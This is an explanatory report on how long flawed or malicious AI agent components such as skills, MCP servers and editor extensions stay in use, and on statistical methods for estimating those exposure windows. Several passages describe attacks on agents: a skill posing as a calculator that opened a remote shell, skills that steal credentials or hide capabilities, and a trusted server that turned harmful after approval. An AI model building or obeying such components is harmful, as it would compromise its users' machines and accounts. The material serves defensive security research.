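# How long flawed or malicious AI agent tools stay in use before they are found and removed

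## Agent components and the dates that bound an exposure window

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands and calling online services. It uses each result to choose the next step. Few agents ship with everything their users need, so people add agent components, which are third-party software or instructions that an agent loads or calls. People usually find these components in a registry, a public catalogue that may or may not check what it lists.

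Some agent components contain a security weakness, and others contain code that steals from the people who install them. In both cases, the exposure window runs from when the bad version enters use until someone fixes, disables or removes it where it runs. The window can last minutes or years. Its length depends largely on the kind of component, because the kinds differ in where they run, what they can reach and who can alter them later.

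### Whose permissions a component runs with

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent follows with its user's permissions. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools to agents through a common message format, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* separates local servers, which run on the user's machine, from remote or hosted ones, which run on the provider's infrastructure. An editor extension adds functions to a program for writing code, and many agents now work inside such programs.

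| Component | Where it runs | Whose permissions | Who can change it after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | The user's machine, or a sandbox in some products | The user's, as far as the agent product allows | The author or marketplace owner, through an update; any program that can write to the skill's folder |
| Local MCP server | The user's machine | Those of the agent application that starts it | The publisher, through a new release or through files the server downloads |
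| Hosted MCP server | The developer's servers | The account access that the user granted | The developer, at any moment |
| Editor extension | The user's machine | Those of the editor | The publisher, usually through automatic updates |

Skills are the newest of these components. Anthropic introduced them in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have adopted the format, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A skill needs only one file, which contains a name, a description and instructions in ordinary prose. At startup, the agent loads only the names and descriptions of its skills. When a request seems to match one, the model reads the full instructions, and if they call for a script, the agent runs it. The model receives the script's output but not its code. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real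 skill that its author presented as a calculator, but whose script opened a connection that gave an attacker interactive control of the machine.

What a skill can access depends on the product running it. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, unless the user turns on its isolation modes. An author may list the tools a skill needs, but the standard does not require products to enforce the list. Claude Code applies it, while Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it. Users approve a skill once, and the approval is tied to the skill's identity rather than its content, so it remains in force even if someone later edits the skill.

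Whether an edit reaches an installed copy depends on how the component is distributed. According to Anthropic, the owner of a marketplace for Claude Code plugins, which can contain skills, pushes changes to a repository, and users run a command to refresh their local copies. Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial* adds that official marketplaces update automatically by default and third-party ones do not. Anthropic's community marketplace pins each plugin, meaning that its catalogue ties the plugin to one exact state of the source files.

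A local MCP server is an ordinary program. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, an attacker who controls one can run any command with the privileges of the agent application. Pinning a package to one version helps only if the package contains all the code it will run. *MAL-2026-4601*, an entry in OSV's public database of bad packages, describes a package named "local-mcp" that fetched programs from a web address whose contents could change at any time, so its behaviour could change even for a user who had pinned it.

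Hosted servers put no code on the user's machine. Praetorian's *MCP Server Security* notes that they cannot directly run code there, but they can take unauthorised actions in the accounts a user has connected. OpenAI warns developers that a malicious remote server can also steal anything that enters the model's context, the text the model is working from.

The developer of a hosted server can change its tools at any time, as Anthropic tells users in *Connector verification* (Anthropic calls a link to such a server a "connector"). PromptArmor tracked 2,517 live connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 for *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* and found that 931 of them (37%) changed in that time. Of these, 21 that could previously only read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it. PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes. Most of the changes were presumably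 ordinary product development, but they could still make a company's May review out of date by July. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that a server users already trust can often gain capabilities or data access without a new approval. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server offered a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use.

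Editor extensions have the broadest permissions by default. Under Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security* rules, an extension can do anything the editor can, including reading and writing files, making network requests and starting other programs. Extensions also update silently. The security firm Koi objected to this in *A Letter to Microsoft* because a publisher can attract installations with a harmless release and alter it afterwards. Microsoft has since added a two-hour wait before most automatic updates but exempts trusted publishers, according to OffSeq's *VS code forces 2 hour cool down for most integrations*.

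### The dates in a flaw's life

Security researchers describe a flaw's life as a series of dates. The Vulnerability Timeline and Exposure Metrics framework (VTEM), from 2015, names nine of them, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, adapt it to public, machine-readable records. VTEM has no date for installation and none for the first observed attack. Agent components need both, which gives a slightly different list:

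- Introduced: someone writes the flaw or the malicious code into a version.
- Installed: the bad version reaches a particular user, through a new installation, an update or a change on a hosted server.
- Discovered: someone other than an attacker recognises the problem.
- Reported: the finder tells the maintainer or the registry.
- Acknowledged: the recipient confirms the report.
- Fixed or delisted: the maintainer releases a repair, or the registry removes the listing.
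- Disclosed: the public learns of the problem.
- First exploited: an attacker first uses it against someone.
- Removed: the bad version stops running for that user, after an update, a shutdown or an uninstallation.

Real cases often depart from this order. Attackers may exploit a flaw before anyone else discovers it, and a finder who gets no answer may disclose the flaw before a fix exists.

For one installation, the exposure window is the removal date minus the installation date. Where the middle dates do fall in the order above, the window splits into stages that add up exactly:

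removed − installed = (discovered − installed) + (reported − discovered) + (acknowledged − reported) + (fixed − acknowledged) + (removed − fixed)

In an invented example, a user installs a flawed skill on 11 March. A researcher discovers the flaw on 30 April and reports it on 2 May. The maintainer acknowledges the report on 5 May and releases a repair on 19 May, and the user updates on 18 June. The stages last 50, 2, 3, 14 and 30 days, for a total window of 99 days. A second user who installs the same version on 10 May and also updates on 18 June has a window of 39 days, because the first three stages had ended before the installation. Each installation of a component therefore has its own window, and reporting a single figure for the component requires a rule for combining them.

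The names of VTEM's measures can mislead. Its "time of exposure" runs only from when a solution is released to when an organisation implements it, which is the last 30 days in the example. Its "time to patch" runs from the report to the fix, which is 17 days. Both figures are correct under their own definitions, but they are far shorter than the example's 99 days.

Disclosure and first exploitation change how dangerous each day is, but they don't add to the sum of the stages. VTEM does include a date for the publication of an exploit, meaning attack code that anyone can read, but this is easy to confuse with the date of the first attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy confused the two because they used a data feed that recorded published exploits as attacks. The error accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. After they corrected it, the number of vulnerabilities apparently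 exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

The last stage depends most on the type of component. When the developer of a hosted server repairs it, every user gets the repair at once, so the fix and the removal happen on the same date. But when a registry delists a skill, copies survive on users' machines and in other repositories, as Li and colleagues observe, so the window stays open. Visual Studio Code falls in between, because the editor automatically uninstalls an extension once Microsoft adds it to a block list. Few public records contain all of these dates, so estimating the length of a window is a statistical problem.

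### Accidental flaws and malice

An accidental flaw is a weakness its author did not intend, while a malicious component is one somebody built or altered to harm its users. The code can look much the same, since a script may read passwords from the computer's settings either to configure itself or to steal them. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it showed harmful behaviour and its implementation pointed to intentional abuse. Their automated scan flagged 4,287 of 98,380 skills as suspicious. When they ran those in isolation, 762 did something that warranted a closer look, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. Because a scan for risky patterns picks up much more than malice, the suspicious and confirmed counts should have different names.

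Who can end the exposure window depends on whether the component is accidentally flawed or malicious. An accidental flaw normally has a maintainer who wants it fixed, so whoever finds it can report it to the maintainer, wait for a repair and urge users to update. The author of a malicious component wants it to last and works to delay discovery. Among the confirmed malicious skills, every one that Liu and colleagues rated as advanced had capabilities missing from its public description, and none of the basic ones did. Reporting a malicious skill to its author would warn the attacker, so the report has to go to the registry or the agent's developer. The "fixed" date then becomes a delisting date, and users need to uninstall the skill because the same attacker would write the next version.

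Some cases fit neither description. An attacker may take over an honest maintainer's account, and the maintainer can then release a clean version after recovering it. An accidental flaw may have no maintainer to fix it, since many popular MCP servers are no longer maintained, according to the NSA. Or the maintainer may deny that there is a flaw. In December 2025 the security firm OX Security contacted Microsoft about its MarkItDown server. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* reports that Microsoft called the behaviour "working as designed" and said the server ran with the same privileges as the user who started it. After a response like this, the maintainer may never acknowledge or fix the reported flaw, and the exposure window closes only when users act for themselves.

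### Install-days and exposed installs

A window measures time for one installation. Comparing incidents also requires counting installations, either as install-days or as exposed installs. Install-days are the sum of the windows, in days, for all affected installations. Exposed installs are the number of installations that ran the bad version, however briefly.

Exposure time and the number of installations that ran a bad version can rank incidents in opposite orders. Suppose one bad version stays on 1,000 installations for 10 days and another stays on 5,000 installations for one hour, with every copy running at least once. The first incident ranks higher by exposure time, and the second ranks higher by the number of installations that ran the bad version.

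| | Install-days | Exposed installs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 installs for 10 days | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 installs for one hour | about 208 | 5,000 |

By install-days the first incident is 48 times as large. By exposed installs the second is five times as large.

For an accidental flaw, install-days are usually the better measure. The flaw does no harm on a machine until an attacker finds it and reaches that machine, so each further day gives attackers another chance. If attackers succeed once per 10,000 install-days, the first incident produces about one victim and the second about 0.02. A credential thief, a component that copies passwords and access keys, can do its harm the first time it runs. If it succeeds on its first run everywhere, the first incident has 1,000 victims and the second 5,000, and removing the component after five days instead of ten would have spared almost nobody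 who had already run it. Removal also does not undo the theft, because stolen keys work until their owners revoke them.

There is some evidence for that speed. Liu and colleagues planted fake credentials in their test environments, ran skills for up to 60 seconds, and watched for any that sent the credentials out. This caught some skills that stole credentials, but it would miss any written to wait longer than a minute, so the confirmed cases are skewed towards skills that act quickly.

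Many malicious components do both kinds of harm, taking what they find at once and then staying to collect more. Let *a* be the harm from the first run and *b* the harm from each day the component remains. The total harm is then 1,000*a* + 10,000*b* for the first incident and 5,000*a* + 208*b* for the second. The ten-day incident is worse only if each day of continued access does more than about 41% as much harm as the first run (*b* > 0.41*a*). A component that watches a busy developer's work might meet that condition, but one that copies a single file of keys would not.

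Download counts overstate exposed installs, especially for skills, because an agent follows a skill's instructions only when a request appears to match its description, and some installed copies never run. Install-days count every day equally, even though some days are more dangerous than others. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite earlier work by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş on 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Install-days before and after disclosure therefore need separate totals, since a few days of exposure after disclosure can cause more harm than months before it.

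## Estimating a window when dates are missing

No single record covers the whole life of a flaw, so a researcher has to piece together its timeline from release logs, security advisories, bug reports and catalogues of attacks. Some of the dates are vague, wrong or missing. The researcher must first choose which interval to measure and find the best available date for each end, then allow for flaws that have no end date because nobody has fixed them or nobody has found them.

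### Choosing the two ends

Kymberlee Price and Jake Kouns, who presented the VTEM framework at a security conference in 2015, objected to "days of risk", a common measure that starts at public disclosure. The measure therefore leaves out the time between discovery and a fix, which can be months, according to Black Hat's *Stranger Danger! What is the Risk from 3rd Party Libraries?* (2015). Besides time to patch and time of exposure, VTEM defines vendor response time (from the report to the vendor's acknowledgement) and total time to patch (from discovery to the fix).

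A study should keep these four measures apart. If it measures most flaws from the report date but uses the disclosure date when the report date is missing, its average mixes two quantities and readers can't reliably compare it with other averages.

None of the four starts when the flaw enters use. Installation dates stay on users' machines, so studies usually have to measure exposure from the release of the first bad version, which gives the longest window any user could have had.

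Even that start can be hard to find. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues traced flaws in 11 open-source projects back to the code changes that introduced them (*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, 2022). Some flaws had several contributing changes and several repairs, so the researchers measured from the first change to the last repair. They left out Linux flaws that led back to the first entry in the project's version history, because that code was older than the history and using the entry's date would have made the flaws look younger than they were.

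For most flaws, the start date had to be estimated from the age of the lines around the repair. In a check on 1,171 flaws with known origins, the estimated windows were too long by 117 days on average, but the individual errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days. The method is therefore nearly useless for a single flaw. It works better for averages because errors in both directions partly cancel, which shrinks the margin of error to about 395 days either way for 20 flaws and 176 days for 100.

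Sometimes an observer can only place a date within a range, which statisticians call interval censoring. For example, a scanner that checks a registry every Monday might find a malicious skill absent on 1 June, present on 8 and 15 June, and gone on 22 June. The skill was available for at least 7 days and at most 21. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) covers the same problem with dates of infection and recommends adjusting for it every time. Its preferred method treats each unknown date as a point somewhere in its range and estimates it along with the model's other unknowns.

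A researcher also has to decide what counts as one case. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) notes that a Linux flaw can have different lifetimes in different maintained versions, because fixes reach them at different speeds. Similarly, a flawed skill copied into five repositories could count as one case or several.

### Taking the earliest evidence

Several sources often give dates for the same event. An accurate report can't come before the event it describes, so if three sources date a fix to 4, 9 and 20 June, the fix existed by 4 June. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore use the earliest date from any source that clearly describes the vulnerability.

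The weakness of this rule is that one false early date overrides any number of correct ones. One catalogue in the data had used the time the vulnerability record was published for 375 of its 3,302 listing dates. Treating those as real listing dates made 157 vulnerabilities appear to have been exploited before disclosure, compared with 69 when they were excluded.

Each date needs its source beside it, partly because the source can show that the date belongs to a document rather than to the flaw. One vendor issued an advisory in 2024 and later revised it to add a 2026 vulnerability. The gap between disclosure and patch was 744 days when measured from the advisory's original date, but 21 days when measured from the revision date.

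Each date also needs a note of its precision. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) covers 24 flaws in MCP software, and 14 of them are dated January 2025. The peak appears because many source records gave only the year, which the researchers' software converted to 1 January. The researchers flagged these dates, so a reader can discount the peak. Without the flag, a flaw dated "2025" and fixed on 20 March that year would seem to have lasted 78 days, though it could have lasted anywhere from 0 to 78.

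When two events share a date and neither has a time, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy record the gap as between minus one and plus one day, in unknown order, rather than as zero. Of the vulnerabilities for which they had both an exploitation date and a patch date, 74% had at least one of the two recorded only to the day. That is precise enough to measure windows of months, but not the window for a malicious package that stays up for three hours.

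### What public records can date

A November 2026 study by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, tests how much can be learned from public, machine-readable records. It covers 3,758 vulnerabilities in software of all kinds, each with some evidence that attackers had exploited it.

| Event | Vulnerabilities with a date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 3,756 | 99.9% |
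| Public disclosure | 3,688 | 98.1% |
| Publication of attack code | 1,367 | 36.4% |
| Patch | 590 | 15.7% |
| Discovery | 362 | 9.6% |
| Report to the vendor | 0 | 0% |
| Vendor's acknowledgement | 0 | 0% |

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could not calculate vendor response time or time to patch for any vulnerability because both vendor-side dates are missing, although proposed record formats now have fields for them. Total time to patch looks more promising, but Red Hat, a Linux distributor, supplied all but one of the discovery dates. Its dates record when Red Hat learned of the flaw, and more than half fall after public disclosure.

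The patch figure is low partly because records often list a patch without a date. Of the 3,168 vulnerabilities with no patch date, 821 have a reference tagged as a patch. One flaw outside the sample counted as unpatched even though its fixed version had come out 20 days before disclosure.

Almost all the exploitation dates are filled in, but most of them (2,401) give the day a catalogue of exploited flaws listed the vulnerability. Only 875 come from first-hand detection, mostly by decoy machines that wait for attacks. Catalogues also add older vulnerabilities in bulk. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed 287 on its catalogue's first day, some of which attackers had presumably been using for years. A total of 1,041 exploitation dates fall on a day of bulk listing or bulk import.

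Comparing exploitation with patching therefore meant discarding 224 of the 590 vulnerabilities that had both dates. Of these, 135 had an exploitation date from a bulk day, and another 89 had two dates whose order could not be determined. Among the remaining 366, the patch evidence came first in 307. In the other 59, it came after the exploitation evidence, by a median of 7.6 days. The gap was under a week for 27 of the 59 and under 30 days for 49, but the longest was 489 days.

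The gap of about a week is not a reliable estimate of how long attackers have before a patch appears. In 50 of the 59 cases, the exploitation date is a catalogue listing, and the attacks may have begun much earlier, which would make the measured gap too short. In 42, the patch date is Red Hat's, and the gap would be too long if the original developers released a fix before that. Nobody knows which error is larger. The 59 cases are also too few and too selectively chosen to represent all 3,758.

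The first version of the measurement, from 28 October, was further off because 40% of its exploitation dates (2,225 of 5,620) were for published attack code, not observed attacks. A program had copied these entries from Exploit-DB, a public archive of such code. A revision of the database's labels had left no label for published attack code, so the program filed each entry as an observed attack.

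After Bonhomme and Dulaunoy relabelled the entries, the number of vulnerabilities with exploitation evidence fell to 3,574, and the median gap before a patch fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. Further corrections and newer data brought the gap to 7.6 days. They never changed the arithmetic. They found the mistake because every date in their system was still linked to the record it came from, which is a good reason to build a database of agent components the same way from the start.

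### Repairs that have not happened yet

A blank in the patch column can mean that a patch exists but nobody recorded its date, or that someone checked and the flaw was still open. In the first case, only more research can supply the date. The second case is right-censored, meaning that the window ends at some unknown time after the last observation. An open case is still informative, because a flaw that has been open for 200 days has a window of at least 200 days.

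*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) follows 53 flaws in MCP servers from their first public report and gives separate averages for fixed and unpatched cases. The fixed ones took 37.3 days on average, while the unpatched ones had been open for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. Neither figure is the average time to a fix, because the first leaves out the slow cases that were still unpatched and the second counts only the days until data collection ended.

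Maintainers made some repair, whether as a priority or not, in 41 of the 53 cases and made none in the other 12. If those 41 are the fixed cases, the flaws were open for about 2,637 days in total, or roughly 64 days per fix. That would be the average time to a fix if the chance of a fix stayed the same from day to day, which is a strong assumption.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator avoids it. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a trial. For flaws, a repair takes the place of a death. The method looks at each day on which a repair happened and asks what share of the cases still open just before that day remained open after it. Multiplying those shares gives the estimated proportion still open at time *t*:

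S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all repair days up to t

Here *d* is the number of repairs on a given day and *n* is the number of cases still open and under observation just before that day.

This example uses ten invented reports about agent components. Maintainers fixed five of them after 5, 12, 30, 60 and 120 days. The other five are still open after 45, 90, 200, 200 and 200 days. The open reports differ in age because people filed them at different times, but the data end on the same date for all of them.

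| Days since report | Open and observed just before | Fixed | Share left open that day | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 12 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 30 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 60 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 120 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 44% |

After the repair on day 30, seven cases remain. One of them has been observed for only 45 days, so it counts in full up to day 45 and then drops out of the count, before day 60. The case that has been open for 90 days drops out in the same way before day 120.

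The median is the first time the estimated share falls to half or below, which here is 120 days. Using only the five fixed cases gives a median of 30 days, which is too short. Treating the open cases as if maintainers had fixed them all on the last day of the data gives 75 days, which is also too short.

Charniga and colleagues warn against dropping open cases for this reason, and software often has too many of them to ignore. *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities* (2021), which studied npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, found that 128 of 693 known flaws had no fix.

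With only ten cases, the estimate is imprecise. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 73% for the share still open after day 120. The method also assumes that cases that drop out are as likely to be closed later as cases of the same age that stay. This is reasonable if they drop out only because the data end, but not if researchers stop following cases that seem unlikely ever to be closed. For example, if the cases last seen at 45 and 90 days belong to maintainers who have abandoned their projects, they should be counted as permanently open, which raises the share still open after day 120 from 44% to 50%.

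### Why the mean and the median differ

The mean window is usually longer than the median. Windows can't be shorter than zero but can last for years, and the extra length of the slowest cases raises the mean but doesn't affect the median.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaws in their 11 projects had a mean lifetime of 1,501 days and a median of 1,078. The median is close to what it would be if every flaw had the same small chance of removal each day. Lifetimes would then follow an exponential distribution, whose median is about 69% of its mean, or about 1,040 days here.

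The median and mean can differ far more when the cases are of different kinds. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study by Allen Householder and colleagues in which the median time until someone published attack code was 2 days and the mean was 91, because most of the code appeared almost at once and a minority appeared very late. Neither number is typical of both groups. For similar reasons, the CIRCL study reports patches that came before exploitation separately from those that came after. The earlier patches preceded exploitation by a median of 188 days, and averaging that with the 7.6-day delays would produce a figure that describes neither group.

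Whether to use the median or the mean depends on the question. Half of the cases last no longer than the median. Install-days depend on the mean, because the total is the number of affected installations multiplied by their average window. A few very long windows may account for most of that total.

The mean is harder to estimate from unfinished cases. In the ten-report example, an estimated 44% of flaws are still open at day 200, and the data can't show how much longer they will last. The average time open within the first 200 days can still be calculated, and it is about 117 days. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) reports medians because a few extreme or unfinished cases affect them less.

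### Flaws that nobody has found yet

The Kaplan-Meier method works for repairs because the researcher has a list of reported flaws that are still unfixed, which the method treats as censored. No such list exists for the stage from introduction to discovery, where the data are right-truncated. A flaw enters the data only when someone discovers it, so a flaw that takes five years to find is completely absent for those five years.

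The Kaplan-Meier formula doesn't help when every case in the data has already ended. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a medical tutorial, points out that the estimate is then just the ordinary proportion. Robinson and colleagues use the method to estimate the time from a flawed npm release to the flaw's publication, and get a median of 71 months. Their database contains only published flaws, so every case has ended and the figure is just the median among flaws found so far. They think it very likely that many more remain undiscovered.

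npm is old enough to have six-year windows, but MCP dates only from November 2024 and skills from October 2025. At the end of 2026, the longest window anyone can observe for a flaw in an MCP server is therefore about two years, and a five-year window cannot appear before late 2029.

The size of this distortion is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose developers introduce flaws at a steady rate for 24 months, and each undiscovered flaw has the same chance of being found every month. A researcher then looks at the flaws found by month 24.

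| True median time to discovery | Share of flaws found by month 24 | Median among those found |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 46% | 5.1 months |
| 36 months | 20% | 6.3 months |
| 71 months | 11% | 6.7 months |

The true median in the last row is almost six times that in the first, but the observed median is only about seven weeks longer. The observed median would never go above about seven months, however slow discovery became. A finding that people discover most known flaws in MCP servers within half a year is therefore compatible with both fast and extremely slow discovery.

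Growth in the number of new flaws makes this worse. If that number doubled every six months, recent flaws would dominate the data, and the highest possible median would fall from about 7.0 months to 4.7. The same effect occurs in growing epidemics, where recently infected people are overrepresented among known cases. Charniga and colleagues recommend following groups forward from their starting dates and correcting for truncation. They advise against also correcting for growth, because the two corrections overlap and make the estimated delays too long.

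### What corrections can recover

One correction counts only flaws introduced early enough to have shown a long delay. Suppose researchers know of 100 flaws in one type of agent component. Developers introduced 40 of them in 2025, and people found 20 of those that year and 20 in 2026. The other 60 were introduced and found in 2026. In the raw data, 80% of the flaws were found in the year they were introduced. But that data can't yet include flaws introduced in 2026 and found in a later year. Counting only the 40 flaws from 2025 lowers the figure to 50%.

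With finer dates, the same reasoning becomes a Kaplan-Meier calculation run backwards in time, as Seaman, Presanis and Jackson explain in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (2021). The calculation starts from the longest observable delay. At each step, it estimates the share of delays up to that length that were exactly that long, counting only cases old enough for a delay of that length to have been observed.

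The method assumes that flaws from different years take equally long to find. This is doubtful for agent components, since a better scanner released in 2026 would speed up the discovery of both new and old flaws. Very few cases are old enough to help estimate the longest delays, and an error in those estimates carries through to the estimates for all shorter delays.

Even when the assumption holds, the 50% applies only to flaws that people find by the end of the year after their introduction. Seaman and colleagues show that the data are equally consistent with any number of other flaws, because the unknown share of flaws found by then cancels out of the equations.

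A researcher can also assume a shape for the whole distribution, fit it to the observed part and extrapolate, but the results depend heavily on the assumed shape. Seaman and colleagues did this for 304 people who had died with COVID-19 in England by 5 April 2020. Their average time from symptoms to death was 7.1 days, but the data did not yet include people who would die more slowly. Using one type of curve, the researchers estimated the true average at 19 days, or 36 days when they fixed the epidemic's growth rate at a value from an earlier study. Across all their models, the estimated share of fatal cases in which the patient lived more than 30 days after first symptoms ranged from 21% to 88%, compared with 2% in the sample.

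Drug safety is a closer parallel to flaw reports, because doctors report side effects only after noticing them. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* (Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues, 2014) studied 64 cases of lymphoma in patients who had taken a class of anti-inflammatory drugs. The estimated average time to onset was 135 weeks without correcting for truncation. With the correction, it was 193 weeks using a Weibull curve, which lets the risk change over time, and 581 weeks using an exponential curve, which keeps the risk constant.

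The Weibull curve fitted the observed cases best, which is some reason to prefer its estimate of 193 weeks, but a good fit over the observed range does not show that the curve is accurate beyond it. Leroy and colleagues also had to assume that doctors were equally likely to report a case whatever its timing. The equivalent assumption for flaws is that researchers pay constant attention, and a single team auditing hundreds of MCP servers in one month would violate it.

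Researchers can learn more by looking for the flaws that are missing from the data. They can take all the skills that a registry published in one month, audit each one two years later, and check which of the flaws somebody had already reported. The unreported flaws then enter the data as open cases with a known age, so ordinary Kaplan-Meier estimation works again.

If the audit finds 30 unreported flaws alongside 10 that people had reported, then 10 out of 40, or 25%, were discovered within two years. Audits miss some flaws, so the estimate also depends on the audit's sensitivity, the share of bad components it flags. If it caught only half of the unreported flaws, there were 60 of them, and the share discovered within two years was 10 out of 70, or about 14%.

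## How long accidental flaws last before discovery, repair and update

In ordinary software, an accidental flaw can go undiscovered for years. It can then take weeks or months for someone to repair it and for users to install the repair. For agent components, researchers have measured repair times fairly well, update times only indirectly, and discovery times hardly at all.

### Discovery in ordinary software

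The best data on discovery come from npm. Robinson and colleagues drew 1.5 million package names at random from a September 2023 snapshot and dropped those no longer available, leaving 1,077,946 packages. They checked everything the current version of each package depends on, directly or through other packages, against two public vulnerability databases and found about 1,500 distinct flaws. The median time from the first vulnerable release to a public advisory was 71 months, or just under six years. Severity made little difference, although critical flaws took about four months longer.

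An advisory usually comes later than the discovery. In 83.1% of cases a fixed version was available before the advisory, and the median time from the first vulnerable release to the fix was 59 months. That is a better upper limit on the wait for discovery, because nobody can deliberately repair a flaw before finding it. (A maintainer can remove one by accident while rewriting code.)

The two medians are 12 months apart, but the median gap between a fix and its advisory is 19 days. Both figures can be right, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. A publisher's backlog may also have delayed some advisories. In June 2018, for example, the bug-reporting platform HackerOne published a large batch of npm flaws within three weeks.

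The sampling method distorts the median in two opposite directions. The sample omits flaws that nobody had found yet, which makes the median too short. But it includes a flaw only if the current version of some package still contained it or depended on something that did. This favors flaws that persisted through years of releases over those that affected one release for a week, which makes the median too long. The start dates may lengthen it further. If an advisory lists every old version as vulnerable because nobody checked when the flaw appeared, the flaw's lifetime is counted from the package's first release.

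### Whether the npm figure carries over

No agent component is old enough to have had a flaw for six years, and most are very young. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, copied the whole official MCP registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers, the earliest published in September 2025. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, sampled 1,000 hosted servers from the same registry on 24 October 2026. Of the 991 with a retrievable history, 581 had first appeared there in about the previous two months. Unless those servers had existed elsewhere before, researchers had had at most about two months to find flaws in them.

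MCP flaws could be found sooner than npm flaws because many are familiar kinds. In 18 of the 24 cases that He and colleagues collected, the software passed input to a command, a file path or a parser without checking it properly. Reviewers know to look for this, but simple scanners are unreliable at detecting it. When Kraishan checked 42 scanner warnings about command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's text run as a command, only 7 were correct.

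Some evidence also suggests that flaws take a long time to be discovered. Popular servers have more potential reviewers, but Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's popularity on GitHub and the number of weaknesses in it. Public records probably contain only a small fraction of existing flaws. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers and, after using hand-checked samples to correct for false alarms, estimated that about 7.6% of them (roughly 1,100) had at least one severe weakness. Most of these accepted network connections without checking who was connecting.

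By contrast, the two studies of reported MCP flaws, both searching up to February 2026, found 24 and 53. The counts differ in date and definition, and a scanner's warning does not prove that an attack would work. Still, a gap this wide suggests that most weaknesses in MCP servers have no public record.

### What the MCP vulnerability dataset can date

The dataset compiled by He and colleagues contains 24 reported MCP flaws, filtered from 119 search records. Many of the excluded records concerned other things abbreviated to MCP, such as chip packaging and Linux drivers. Eleven of the flaws are in servers, eight in client applications and five in the software kits that developers use to build both. Twenty-one are rated critical or high severity.

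The 24 records cannot be used to measure how long flaws last. Most give neither the start nor the end of the exposure window, because affected version ranges and links to repairs are not consistently available. The disclosure dates are also unreliable. Twenty records give only a year, so they carry a placeholder date of 1 January. These 20 are among the 21 records dated January 2025 or January 2026, so at most one of those 21 dates is real. The apparent burst of seven disclosures in January 2026 is therefore unreliable, as is the larger peak in January 2025. The seven must still have been disclosed in the first two months of 2026, because the data end in February.

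Errors in version numbers can also leave users unsure whether they are still exposed to a flaw. For one flaw in the MCP kit for the TypeScript programming language, a paper by He and colleagues lists version 1.25.1 as both the last vulnerable version and the repaired one.

A few records are enough to set an upper limit on how long a flaw lasted. Anthropic repaired two critical flaws in its server for Git, a version-control program, in version 2025.12.17, whose number is evidently a date. MCP came out in November 2024, so the flaws could have been in use in an MCP server for at most about 13 months before the repair. He and colleagues think too little time has passed since MCP's release to draw conclusions about how long its flaws last, and they call for studies over several years.

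### Whether AI bug finding has shortened discovery

AI systems can now find and confirm flaws in real software without human help, so earlier measurements of how long flaws last may no longer apply. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared public records from 2026 with those from the previous decade. The number of CVE records, which are public entries for individual vulnerabilities, rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Where the age of the code was available, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent from July to October 2026 as in 2025.

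A rush of ten-year-old flaws can be a sign of faster discovery, even though each of them took at least ten years to find. In an invented example, developers introduce 100 flaws a month, and each undiscovered flaw has a 1% chance of being found every month. The backlog settles at 10,000 flaws, and the average flaw is 100 months old when someone finds it. If better tools then raise the monthly chance to 5%, the average time to find a new flaw falls from 100 months to 20.

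| Time since the tools improved | Discoveries per month | Average age at discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 100 | 100 months |
| Just after | 500 | 100 months |
| 1 year | 320 | 97 months |
| 5 years | 120 | 47 months |
| Eventually | 100 | 20 months |

The number of discoveries jumps immediately, but the average age of the flaws found barely changes in the first year because nearly all of them come from the backlog. A study that measured only the age of newly found flaws would miss a fivefold improvement. In the 2026 records, the share of old flaws even rose, by 6 to 9 percentage points among flaws of known age. That would happen if the new tools were especially good at finding flaws that people had overlooked for years.

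Other figures also suggest that flaws have become easier to find. The number of people and groups credited with a finding was 2.6 times as high as a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to first-time recipients. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025.

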